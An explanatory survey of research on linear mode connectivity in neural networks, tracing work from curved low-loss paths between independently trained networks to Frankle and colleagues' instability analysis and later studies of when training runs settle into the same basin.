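# Linear mode connectivity: from runs that share an initialisation to independently trained networks

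## What is linear mode connectivity, and what was known before it?

Two trained neural networks of the same architecture are linearly mode connected when every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the two at its ends. A "mode" is a well-trained set of weights. Researchers use linear mode connectivity to study the shape of the function that training minimises, and to decide whether two training runs have reached effectively the same solution. The definition in general use comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). By then, several groups had already found curved paths between trained networks along which performance stayed good, and had found that networks on the straight line between the same endpoints performed badly.

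### Weights, training and the ways two runs can differ

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier used throughout this literature, has about 274,000 weights. Listed in order, they are the coordinates of one point in a 274,000-dimensional space, and any other setting of the weights is another point in that space. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the right answers over some set of examples. Every point has a loss, which can be pictured as a height above the space of weights, and these heights form a surface called the loss landscape.

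Training starts from random weights, called the initialisation, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a full run may last a hundred epochs or more.

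Error is the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong. Loss also depends on how confident the classifier is. If all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero but keep their ranking, its guesses stay the same but its loss goes up. Both can be measured on the training data or on test data that the network never saw. A path between two networks can therefore be flat by one measure but not by another, as happens in several of the experiments below.

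Two networks with the same architecture and training settings can still come out different for three reasons. They may start from different initialisations, or train on different samples of data, such as two halves of one dataset. Even with the same initialisation and data, the training runs may use a different order of examples and different random data augmentation, such as crops and flips of the images. Frankle and colleagues call this last kind of randomness SGD noise. These sources of difference cannot all be varied separately, because two runs on different samples cannot share a data order. In most of this literature, "independently trained" means trained on the same data with different initialisations and different SGD noise.

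### Interpolation and the barrier

Write W₁ and W₂ for the weights of two trained networks, and E(W) for the error of the network with weights W. Linear interpolation forms the network aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂ for every a between 0 and 1, so that each weight is a weighted average of the two corresponding weights. Nobody trains these in-between networks. They are whatever the averaging produces. The barrier on the line is

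sup over a in [0, 1] of E(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂), minus ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)),

where the supremum is, for practical purposes, the highest value on the line. If the two networks misclassify 8% and 9% of the test images, and the worst network between them misclassifies 35%, then the mean of the ends is 8.5% and the barrier is 26.5 percentage points. The same formula with loss in place of error gives a loss barrier. Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 evenly spaced values of a, so a measured barrier can understate the true one but not overstate it, and they count anything under 2 points as no barrier.

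Two networks are mode connected if some path between them, of any shape, has a barrier of about zero. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path. A low-loss region where straight lines between trained networks meet no barrier is usually called a basin, though many authors use the word more loosely.

Papers also use a second version of the formula. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the mean of the two endpoint values, as above, but *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) follows Entezari and colleagues and subtracts the value at each a on a straight line between the two endpoint values. The two versions agree when the endpoint values are equal. If the error climbs steadily from 8% to 9%, the mean version gives a barrier of half a percentage point and the straight-line version gives zero. The difference matters little as long as the two networks are about equally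 good, which the definition in *BUMP* requires.

Convexity along a line rules out a barrier, but a zero barrier does not imply convexity. A function is convex along a line if its graph never rises above the straight chord between any two of its points. The graph therefore lies on or below the chord between the two ends, which leaves no barrier (with unequal ends, the mean version still leaves the half-difference just described). Now suppose the loss is 8 at both ends, and between them it dips to 5, climbs to 7 in the middle and dips to 5 again. It never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero, but no convex function could have the hump in the middle. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), go too far when they read a zero barrier as a sign of "flat or positive curvature", because a zero barrier limits how high the loss rises along the line but does not determine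 its shape.

### Curved paths, 2016 to 2018

The first well-known use of linear interpolation on neural networks was within a single training run. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found that the loss was smooth and free of obstacles along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. They noted in passing that the straight line between two different minima can contain a barrier. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirms the smooth path on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but reports that in larger modern settings the loss stays high until close to the end point. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (2021), Vlaar and Frankle found that the shape of the loss along such a line does not track final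 test accuracy, so a barrier is not evidence of how well the optimiser did.

Freeman and Bruna (2016) asked in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* whether the set of all weights with loss below a given level is connected, meaning that a path within the set joins any two of its points. If this holds at every level, the loss has no strict local minimum worse than the global one. They proved an approximate version for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (units that output zero for negative inputs). Any two such networks with loss at most λ are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and ε, where ε shrinks at the rate m^(−1/n) as the number of hidden units m grows, for inputs of n dimensions.

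That rate is very slow. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving a bound of this form takes 2^784 times as many hidden units. The theorem shows that width helps in principle, but it can hardly explain the behaviour of networks used in practice. It also concerns the expected loss over the whole data distribution, with a penalty on the weights, rather than the loss on a finite training set. Freeman and Bruna also gave a counterexample for narrow networks. With two hidden units, a network and its copy with the units swapped can both have a loss near zero, while every path between them passes through a point with a loss of at least ½.

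Freeman and Bruna's experiments were more encouraging. Their method, Dynamic String Sampling, trains two networks to a chosen loss, takes a point between them, trains that to the same loss, and checks the straight segments joining it to the original two. If the loss rises too high along a segment, the method repeats the procedure there. Except for a counterexample built to fail, they could connect every pair they tried, on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction. But the paths grew longer and needed more intermediate networks as the target loss fell, and the CIFAR-10 networks reached only 80% accuracy.

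Two groups closed that gap in early 2018, independently of each other. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, train the path itself. They begin with two networks from different initialisations and freeze them as the ends, ŵ₁ and ŵ₂. Between them they place one further set of weights, θ, which acts as the bend. A quadratic Bezier curve, for example, has the form

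φ(t) = (1 − t)²ŵ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ŵ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

At each iteration the procedure draws a random t, builds the network φ(t), and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of training data, as in ordinary training. It then applies that gradient to θ alone, scaled by 2t(1 − t), the coefficient of θ in φ(t), so θ moves most for points in the middle of the curve and barely moves for points near the ends. Repeating this many times lowers the average loss over the curve. An epoch takes less than one and a half times as much computation as an ordinary one. Networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and spread, need one extra pass over the data for each point on the finished curve to recompute those statistics.

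Garipov and colleagues compared the curve with the straight line between the same two networks. The table gives test error in per cent. CIFAR-100 is the same kind of task as CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes.

| Networks and data | The two ends | Worst point, straight line | Worst point, Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 to 7.0 | 90 | 7.0 |
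| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 to 5.7 | 80 | 6.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.5 to 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4 to 29.9 | 99 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

The midpoint between two good VGG-16 networks has 90% error on CIFAR-10, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes. An indirect path about one and a half times as long as the straight line between them adds almost no error. On MNIST, by contrast, even the straight line adds less than two percentage points of error.

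Flat error along a path is weak evidence on its own, as Garipov and colleagues show, because such a path exists between any two networks with rectified linear units and no batch normalisation. Shrinking the weights of every layer by a factor t, and the biases of layer i by tⁱ, scales all the final outputs equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. A path can therefore shrink one network to zero and then grow the other from there, keeping its accuracy everywhere except at the origin. The trained curves are not paths of this kind, because the training loss stays low along them, whereas it rises steeply when the weights are shrunk this way. Averaging the outputs of 50 networks along a bent path between two ResNet-164s also gave 21.03% error on CIFAR-100, against 22.0% for averaging the two ends alone, so the path runs through networks that make different mistakes.

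Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed their method from chemistry, where it serves to find the easiest route of a molecule from one state to another. It is called AutoNEB, for automated nudged elastic band, and it relaxes a chain of networks:

1. Place a few networks, the pivots, at equal spacing on the straight line between the two ends, which stay fixed.
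2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each pivot, remove the part that points along the chain, and move the pivot downhill by what is left. Without that removal the pivots would slide down towards the ends and leave the high stretch unsampled.
3. Space the pivots evenly along the chain again, and go on for a thousand steps or more.
4. Measure the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbours, and insert a new pivot wherever it rises well above the straight estimate.
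5. Repeat for 14 cycles, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

AutoNEB can settle on a bad path. In that case Draxler and colleagues look for a detour through a third network, since the highest point of two joined paths is just the higher of their two highest points. (Straight lines do not chain in this way. A line from A to B and another from B to C may both be flat while the direct line from A to C crosses high ground.)

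The study used ten networks per architecture. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.016 at the ends of the path to 0.032 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%, and for a 100-layer DenseNet it rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The narrowest network, with a single convolutional layer of 12 channels, had a rise of 2.2 points in test error. CIFAR-100 was harder throughout. For ResNet-56, training loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298 along the path, and test error from 30.3% to 32.4%.

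Draxler and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to spare capacity. Two hidden units cannot swap places without degrading the output during the swap, unless a third unit temporarily replaces one of them.

These results showed that, for the architectures studied, trained networks are not isolated points at the bottoms of separate valleys. Draxler and colleagues also argued that the low-loss part of weight space is a single connected piece. This remains a conjecture, supported by samples of networks that SGD reaches. Theory does not guarantee it at finite width, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs cases in which different optimisers provably end up in different pieces of the zero-loss set, with a barrier between them.

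### How the curved paths have fared since

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, could not reliably reproduce the 2018 results. They ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with the original code and settings, and the highest training loss on each path was between 0.52 and 1.65, far above the published 0.032. Part of the gap may arise because the published figure is an average taken after bad paths had been replaced with the best detours through ten networks.

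Tian and colleagues' criticism of Garipov and colleagues depends on the difference between initialisation and SGD noise. The training script released with the 2018 paper sets the random seed to 1 by default, so running it twice without changing the seed gives two networks with the same initialisation. Tian and colleagues did this with VGG-16 and measured the cosine similarity of the two networks' weights, which is 1 for weights that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 across layers, compared with values close to zero for a network with another seed. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the published curves join closely related networks, because the 2018 paper reports different random initialisations and its curve experiments ran in TensorFlow, whereas the released script uses PyTorch. Their stronger evidence comes from running the released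 method on two VGG-16s with different seeds. The training loss on the curve exceeded 1.15, compared with about 0.04 in the 2018 paper. This is only one pair of networks, but it casts some doubt on the claim that a single bend is enough.

An alternative algorithm from Tian and colleagues gives stronger evidence that low-loss paths exist. It moves a few layers of one network slightly towards the other, rescales the moved weights to their original spread (averaging unrelated weights shrinks it), trains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats, gradually including more layers. On at least ten pairs of ResNet-18s with different seeds, it kept the training loss at about 0.04 or below. It also works on newer architectures, including a small transformer. However, the path is far more complex than a curve with one bend, with some 35,000 small moves that take 21 hours to compute on a fast processor.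 For ResNet-18, the test loss also rises along the path. Both approaches remain in use. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) trains a Bezier curve with two bends on the objective of Garipov and colleagues, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies the layer-by-layer algorithm to small models that add numbers modulo 97.

Nearly all of this evidence came from classifiers until Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the layer-by-layer algorithm to a diffusion model and a contrastive model. The diffusion model generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and the contrastive model, NanoCLIP, learns to match photographs with their captions. They trained two networks of each kind from different seeds. Training loss stayed below 0.04 on the path between the diffusion models. On the path between the NanoCLIP models, it stayed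 below 0.09 and training accuracy never fell below 95%. AutoNEB failed on the same NanoCLIP pair, with loss peaking at 6.69 and accuracy falling to 5%.

The two diffusion models are connected in training loss, which the algorithm enforces, but much less clearly in what they produce. The test loss on the path between them climbed to 0.15, not much better than the 0.18 that AutoNEB reached, before settling near 0.04 at the far end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the path. By the standard measure of image quality, images from networks in the middle were generally worse than those from networks at the ends.

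These experiments do not explain why the loss rises along the straight line between two networks. The networks compared in 2018 differed in both initialisation and SGD noise, so either could have caused the barrier. Curved paths cannot show which, because each bend has as many adjustable parameters as the network itself, and finding a low-loss path depends partly on how hard one searches. A straight line has no adjustable parameters, so the two end networks and the data fully determine the barrier. One can therefore change a single source of difference between the runs and see whether the barrier disappears.

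## What did Nagarajan and Kolter find in 2019?

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained two fully connected networks from the same initial weights on two separate samples of MNIST. They found that test error stayed flat along the straight line between the two networks' trained weights. Frankle and colleagues later called this "the only extant example" of linear mode connectivity before their own work.

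The finding takes up one paragraph and one plot in an appendix. The paper is about the mathematics of why large networks do well on data they have not seen. It won the Outstanding New Directions Paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, and none of the four reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with it mentions the interpolation.

### Why they measured distances between networks

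A network with more weights than training examples can memorise even random labels, so it is puzzling that such networks usually have low error on test data too. Most attempts at an explanation prove an upper bound on the gap between test error and training error, and most of those bounds rest on uniform convergence. Choose a set H of networks that contains whichever one the training will produce. A uniform convergence bound is a number ε such that, for all but a small fraction of possible training sets S,

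|test error of h − error of h on S| ≤ ε, for every network h in H at once.

Since the inequality holds for everything in H, it holds for the trained network. The drawback is that one badly behaved network in H is enough to spoil the bound, so H should be small. If H contains every network of a given architecture, ε comes out larger than 1, which is useless for an error rate. Theorists therefore restricted H to networks near the initialisation, hoping that SGD does not travel far. Leaving out constants and factors for depth and width, their bounds look roughly like

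(product of the layers' spectral norms × distance from initialisation) / (γ√m),

where m is the number of training examples, γ is a margin of confidence, and a layer's spectral norm is the most by which its weights can stretch an input. (The exact formulas also rescale each layer's distance by its norm.)

Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bound grows with the number of training examples m, despite the √m in its denominator, because the numerator grows faster. In their experiments, the distance from initialisation grew roughly as m^0.42 and the product of spectral norms in proportion to m. Two leading bounds rose as m^0.68, while the test error fell as m^(−0.43). At those rates, sixteen times as much data makes the bounds about 6.6 times larger and cuts the test error to less than a third.

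Replacing distance from the initialisation with distance from the centre of the region where SGD ends up does not repair the formula. The repair would require that region to be small, even though SGD travels a long way to reach it. To test this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained from one initialisation on two independently drawn training sets and measured the distance between the final weights, which is a lower limit on the region's diameter. That distance also grew as m^0.42. They then tested networks whose weights lay between those of the two trained networks.

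### The experiment and its result

The networks had five layers of weights and a width of 1024. They were trained with SGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. Training stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, meaning the network's output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10. Training needs a rule like this because a network that already classifies its examples correctly can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its weights. The rule also makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. According to a blog post by Locus Lab, the authors' research group, the MNIST networks had no biases.

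The interpolation uses the same settings. An early version of the paper shows it next to the distance measurements and labels the ends of the line as the same pair of networks. The main text gives the depth as five, but an appendix gives six layers. Nagarajan's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, includes the same experiments and also gives five.

Test error stayed about the same along the line from one network to the other. Nagarajan and Kolter contrasted this with the curved paths of 2018, which joined networks from different initialisations, and concluded that from a fixed initialisation SGD "explores the same basin in the test loss minimum" whatever training set it gets. This is somewhat stronger than their plot supports, because the plot shows error rather than loss. Nearly constant error between networks trained on two training sets also does not show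 that the networks from all possible training sets lie in one basin, although it makes the idea plausible.

### The paradox about width

Nagarajan and Kolter saw a paradox here. The region that SGD explores gets wider as the training set grows, which makes H larger and the bound worse. Yet researchers have long associated wide minima, in which the weights can shift somewhat without much harm, with good generalisation.

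A bound is only an upper limit, so a loose one can rise while the true gap falls. The paper's main theorem concerns how loose these bounds can be, and its central example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates and many coordinates of pure noise. Training produces weights with one part, w₁, that points along the real difference between the classes and another, w₂, that is a sum of the noise in the training examples. On a new input, w₂ contributes almost nothing, so the test error is tiny. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a set that was just as likely to be drawn as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover both sets, so it cannot be smaller than 1 − ε, even if H contains only classifiers that training actually produces, all with test error below ε.

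The same example shows how two solutions can be far apart with no barrier between them. Two training sets of equal size give the same w₁ and unrelated w₂, so the distance between the solutions grows as √m. At the midpoint of the line, w₁ is unchanged, but the two noise vectors w₂ partly cancel, and their average is shorter by a factor of √2. The midpoint is, if anything, a better classifier than either end. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks also learn a simple part plus noise specific to the training set. If so, a flat line on MNIST is not surprising. But they did not test the conjecture, and the linear case is much easier because averaging the weights of two linear classifiers also averages their outputs, which is not true of networks with several layers.

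The bounds have had their defenders. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, applied uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate for the trained classifier and then bounded the trained classifier's error in terms of the surrogate's. In an example inspired by Nagarajan and Kolter's, this does give a useful bound. A wide explored region is therefore an obstacle to applying uniform convergence directly, and perhaps not to every use of it. (Dziugaite and Roy were also co-authors of the paper by Frankle and colleagues.)

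The association between wide minima and good generalisation now looks weaker than it did in 2019, at least when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume of minima. Starting from a trained network, they moved in 500 random directions, recorded the distance r at which the training loss passed 0.1, and estimated the volume from the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. They compared networks trained on a small part of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with networks trained on more of it, using the training loss on the small part for both. The networks trained on less data sat in much larger minima and generalised far worse. When they kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, larger volume went with better test accuracy.

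Estimates of this kind are rough, because in so many dimensions the largest r dominates the average. On two small artificial tasks, Fan and colleagues also found cases where the networks trained on less data had the smaller minima. Still, minima could shrink while the explored region widens. Fan and colleagues used training loss to measure the room around one network in random directions. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance between two networks, and checked only that test error stayed flat on the line joining them.

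### An earlier sighting, and how much MNIST can show

Researchers at Google had seen nearly the same thing three years earlier. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) were developing federated learning, in which phones train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages their weights. To find out whether such averages work, they trained pairs of small networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on non-overlapping samples of 600 MNIST images for 20 epochs. They measured the loss on the full training set at 50 points along the line through each pair. The average of the two networks was bad when their initialisations differed, but when they shared one, its loss was significantly lower than that of either network.

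Nagarajan and Kolter's example was not quite the only one, although *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) also credits them with discovering linearly connected modes. They used a larger and deeper network than McMahan and colleagues and trained it much more thoroughly. McMahan and colleagues stopped training at about the point where their networks began to overfit 600 images, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter continued until nearly every training example had a wide margin.

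McMahan and colleagues' 2016 experiment included a comparison pair with different initialisations, which Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 experiment lacked. This matters because error on MNIST can stay nearly flat even between networks with different initialisations. In Garipov and colleagues' MNIST experiment, it rose so little between such networks that Frankle and colleagues' threshold would count it as no barrier. Flat test error on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the shared initialisation made the difference. McMahan and colleagues' loss curves are better evidence because they clearly separate the pair with a shared initialisation from the pair without one. Nagarajan and Kolter reported neither loss nor training error along their line, and they tried only fully connected networks on this one easy dataset.

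In both studies the two samples came from the same pool of images, so they differed only by chance. Data on different people's phones differ systematically, and results for data of that kind are mixed. A 2023 poster by ICICLE, an American research institute, reports that in federated training from a shared initialisation, networks trained on differently skewed data soon diverged into different basins. Loss was higher on the line between a network trained on evenly mixed data and each of the networks trained on skewed data. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), however, found low-loss lines on MNIST and CIFAR between a network that went on to learn a second task alone and one that learned both tasks together. Both started from a network already trained on the first task, rather than from random weights.

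### Different data, or the same data in a different order

The line that Nagarajan and Kolter plotted in 2019 joins networks trained on different samples, so their result is not about data order. They also trained networks on the same sample in two different orders, but for those runs they reported only the distance between the final weights, which grew with the size of the training set about as fast as the distance from initialisation.

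The distance between two trained networks does not by itself show whether there is a loss barrier between them. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained five convolutional networks on MNIST from one initialisation, each with its own shuffle of the data. All pairs ended up about equally far apart, and the same happened when the networks shared their first ten epochs of training. Lipton inferred that reshuffling was enough to send them "towards different local minima", but did not check the loss on the lines between them. Nagarajan and Kolter's networks were also far apart, yet the loss was flat along the line between them, so Lipton's may well have been connected too.

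Runs that see the same examples in a different order minimise the same training loss, so one can ask whether they reach the same basin of it. Runs on different samples minimise different training losses but have the expected loss on new data in common, which is why Nagarajan and Kolter wrote of a basin in the test loss. Their runs differed in order as well as in data, so the flat loss along the line between the networks makes it likely that order alone would not have separated them either. This fits the near-stability that Frankle and colleagues later found in LeNet, a small fully connected network, on MNIST.

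Frankle and colleagues describe the two samples as "disjoint subsets of MNIST", but Nagarajan and Kolter describe them only as independent random draws, which may overlap. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so two disjoint samples of equal size could contain at most 30,000 each.

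## When does the order of the training data stop mattering?

Frankle and colleagues fixed both the initialisation and the training set, so two runs could differ only through SGD noise. For every network except the smallest, two runs from the same initial weights still ended with a very large barrier between them. The barrier disappeared when the runs shared the first 1.5% to 20% of training, depending on the network. After that point, the order of the data still affected the final weights but not which basin they lay in, at least as judged by test error.

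### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020, call their method instability analysis. It takes a splitting point k in a training run of T steps:

1. Initialise a network at random and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of the network as it stands.
3. Train each copy for the remaining T − k steps, with its own random data order and augmentation.
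4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the two final networks, using 30 mixing values.

They call this barrier the network's instability at step k. They average it over three initialisations with three data orders each, and count the network as stable at k if the average is below 2 percentage points. The copies share only their initial weights when k = 0 and are identical when k = T, so every network becomes stable eventually, and the important question is how early.

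The 2-point margin allows for noise and matches the rises in error along the curved paths found in 2018. It is large relative to the error of an accurate network. A ResNet-20 with an error of 8.3% still counts as stable if the error reaches 10.2% partway along the line, and a LeNet with an error of 1.7% would count as stable even if its error doubled.

### When each network became stable

When the copies split at initialisation, LeNet's error on MNIST rose by less than one percentage point along the line. For the four larger networks, training and test error both rose to the level of random guessing. SGD noise alone can therefore produce a barrier as high as those found in 2018 between networks that also differed in initialisation.

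The barrier fell as the splitting point moved later. The table gives the splitting point at which the barrier dropped below 2 percentage points of test error. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are larger image classifiers, and ImageNet is a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

| Network and data | Weights | Length of training | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
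| LeNet, MNIST | 266,000 | 24,000 steps | initialisation | 0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | 63,000 steps | step 2,000 | 3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 million | 63,000 steps | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.5 million | 90 epochs | epoch 18 | 20% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 27.1 million | 171 epochs | epoch 28 | 16% |

The number of weights does not explain these differences. VGG-16 has more than fifty times as many weights as ResNet-20, yet it became stable on CIFAR-10 in half the time. The copies shared about five epochs of training for ResNet-20 and two and a half for VGG-16, so each image had been used only a few times before the copies were trained separately.

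A falling learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each training step) does not explain the stability either, because the networks became stable before their rates fell. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained at a constant rate of 0.1 until step 32,000, long after they had become stable. ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 18, and its rate first dropped at epoch 30.

For LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training error and test error gave essentially the same barriers. For the two ImageNet networks, the barrier in training error was slightly higher than the barrier in test error at every splitting point. ResNet-50 therefore became stable later on the training set than on the test set, and Inception-v3 did not become stable on the training set at any splitting point that Frankle and colleagues tested.

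That limits what we can learn from the ImageNet results about the loss landscape, since SGD moves on the landscape of the training loss and the figures of 20% and 16% measure how well the in-between networks do on new images. The gap may exist because the two final networks fit the training images more closely than new ones, so they have more accuracy to lose on the training images when their weights are mixed. The gap was small, though, and Inception-v3's training barrier followed the same downward trend.

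### Whether shorter training explains the result

If the copies split later, they start from a more developed network and also have fewer steps left in which to drift apart. If stability depended only on the number of remaining steps, it would provide no information about the state of the network at step k.

Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but trained both copies for the full T steps after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. This gave the copies as much time to separate, and steps as large, as copies split at initialisation. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the cause must lie in the state that the copies inherited.

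The control was hardly necessary at the points where these two networks become stable. A ResNet-20 split at step 2,000 still has 61,000 of its 63,000 steps to go, so the control adds only 2,000. It is more informative for later splits, where the original procedure leaves the copies much less time to train. The ImageNet networks had no such control, but a ResNet-50 split at epoch 18 still trains for another 72 epochs. Copies split at initialisation train for all 90 epochs and end up separated by a barrier as high as it can be, so losing a fifth of the training time seems unlikely to remove it.

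### Two phases of training

Based on these results, Frankle and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, SGD noise determines which linearly connected region the network will reach. In the second, that region is fixed, and the noise determines only where in it the network ends up.

The second phase can begin when the network is still far from trained. Copies that split during this phase end up with different weights and can give different answers to individual examples, even though the overall error stays level along the line between them. The boundary between the phases depends on a threshold, because the barrier declines gradually as k increases. The splitting point in the table is the k at which the barrier falls below 2 points.

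*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment, mostly with ResNet-20 and also with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. It confirms that the loss on the line between the two copies falls as the shared period gets longer, and that this period can be short compared with the whole of training. It also measures the curvature of the loss along the line and finds a barrier in curvature that persists to later splitting points than the barrier in loss. The loss can therefore be flat along the line while the networks in the middle sit in a narrower part of the landscape than the two at the ends.

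### What makes a network stable earlier

Frankle and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with gentler settings, using either a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 or warmup, in which the rate rises gradually to its full value over the first 30,000 steps. Either change made heavily pruned versions of the networks stable from initialisation, which they were not under the standard settings. The gentler settings also reduced accuracy. ResNet-20 fell from 91.7% to 88.8% with the low rate and to 89.7% with warmup (to a peak rate of only 0.03), while VGG-16 with warmup lost only 0.3 points.

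In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest case in which a barrier appears for unpruned networks. They split their networks only at initialisation, so their results show which settings make a network stable from the start, but only suggest what might move a later splitting point.

They began with stacks of linear layers, trained on MNIST. Such a stack can compute only what a single linear layer can, and a single layer has a convex loss, so it can have no barrier. When they trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, even an eight-layer stack stayed connected. They then switched to Adam, which scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. A four-layer stack had a barrier of 0.07 points in test error at a learning rate of 0.001, and 47.7 points at 0.005. With eight layers, the barrier was 73.8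 points even at the lower rate. So multiplying several layers of weights together can be enough to create a large barrier without any non-linear units, depending on how the optimiser updates the weights.

Altıntaş and colleagues found almost no barrier when they trained a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units using SGD. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.005, the barrier was 2.9 points, and warmup over the first ten of 200 epochs cut it to 0.2. At a rate of 0.001, it was 0.06 points without warmup. A low learning rate may partly explain LeNet's stability, since Frankle and colleagues trained it with Adam at 0.0012. Warmup changed only the first 5% of training, so its effect on the barrier is further evidence that the early steps determine whether two runs will be connected.

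The architecture and the data also affected the barrier. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced it with a layer that processes the same small patches but has separate weights for each, the barrier stayed low, whereas the ordinary convolutional layer raised it. They also found larger barriers on harder datasets, after allowing for the lower accuracy. This agrees with the late splitting points on ImageNet, although Frankle and colleagues' ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks also differ in architecture and training settings.

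The effect of batch size is less clear. Altıntaş and colleagues (2023) report that neither changing the batch size nor adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made a significant difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, later found that quadrupling the batch size made training ResNets on CIFAR-10 more stable, while weight decay made it less stable. They cite the 2023 paper as agreeing with them on batch size, but that paper's summary does not support this. The choice of networks may explain some of the discrepancy, since the 2023 experiments focused on small ones that were already close to stable.

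The two studies agree on other points. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam reduced stability and that extending warmup from 2% to 20% of training increased it. Their most stable network had eight layers instead of twenty, with twice as many channels in each. Even when they trained this network with the long warmup, changes made at initialisation led to a barrier.

### How small a difference is enough

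Instability analysis gives the two copies different noise at every step after the split, so it cannot show whether the barrier comes from the steady accumulation of differences or from a few early ones that training magnifies. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by removing the noise. They trained a network to step t, copied it, made one small change to the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies on the same batches with the same augmentation, so any barrier at the end must come from that change.

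They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one extra batch, like an additional training step whose size the experimenters choose. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers with the same relative spread across layers as the initial weights. They expressed both sizes as a fraction of the scale of the initial weights, and measured the barrier in training loss, mainly for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

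At initialisation, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to cause a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then altered fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing just one reliably had the same effect. But the same changes caused much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. By halfway, only a very large change, about 10% of the initial scale, still caused a barrier.

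The order of the data therefore has no special role in the first phase. Any early difference between two runs can lead them to different basins, even if both see the data in the same order. Kwok and colleagues list small irregularities in GPU computation among the sources of noise in ordinary training.

These experiments support the claim that the early part of training is decisive, and stability appears to rise even faster in them than in the 2020 results. However, the two sets of percentages measure different things. A network may recover from one small perturbation at 0.5% of training and still be unstable to SGD noise, which perturbs it again at every later step. Kwok and colleagues also used different training settings, with warmup and a steadily falling learning rate, and replaced batch normalisation with a variant that does not depend on the batch.

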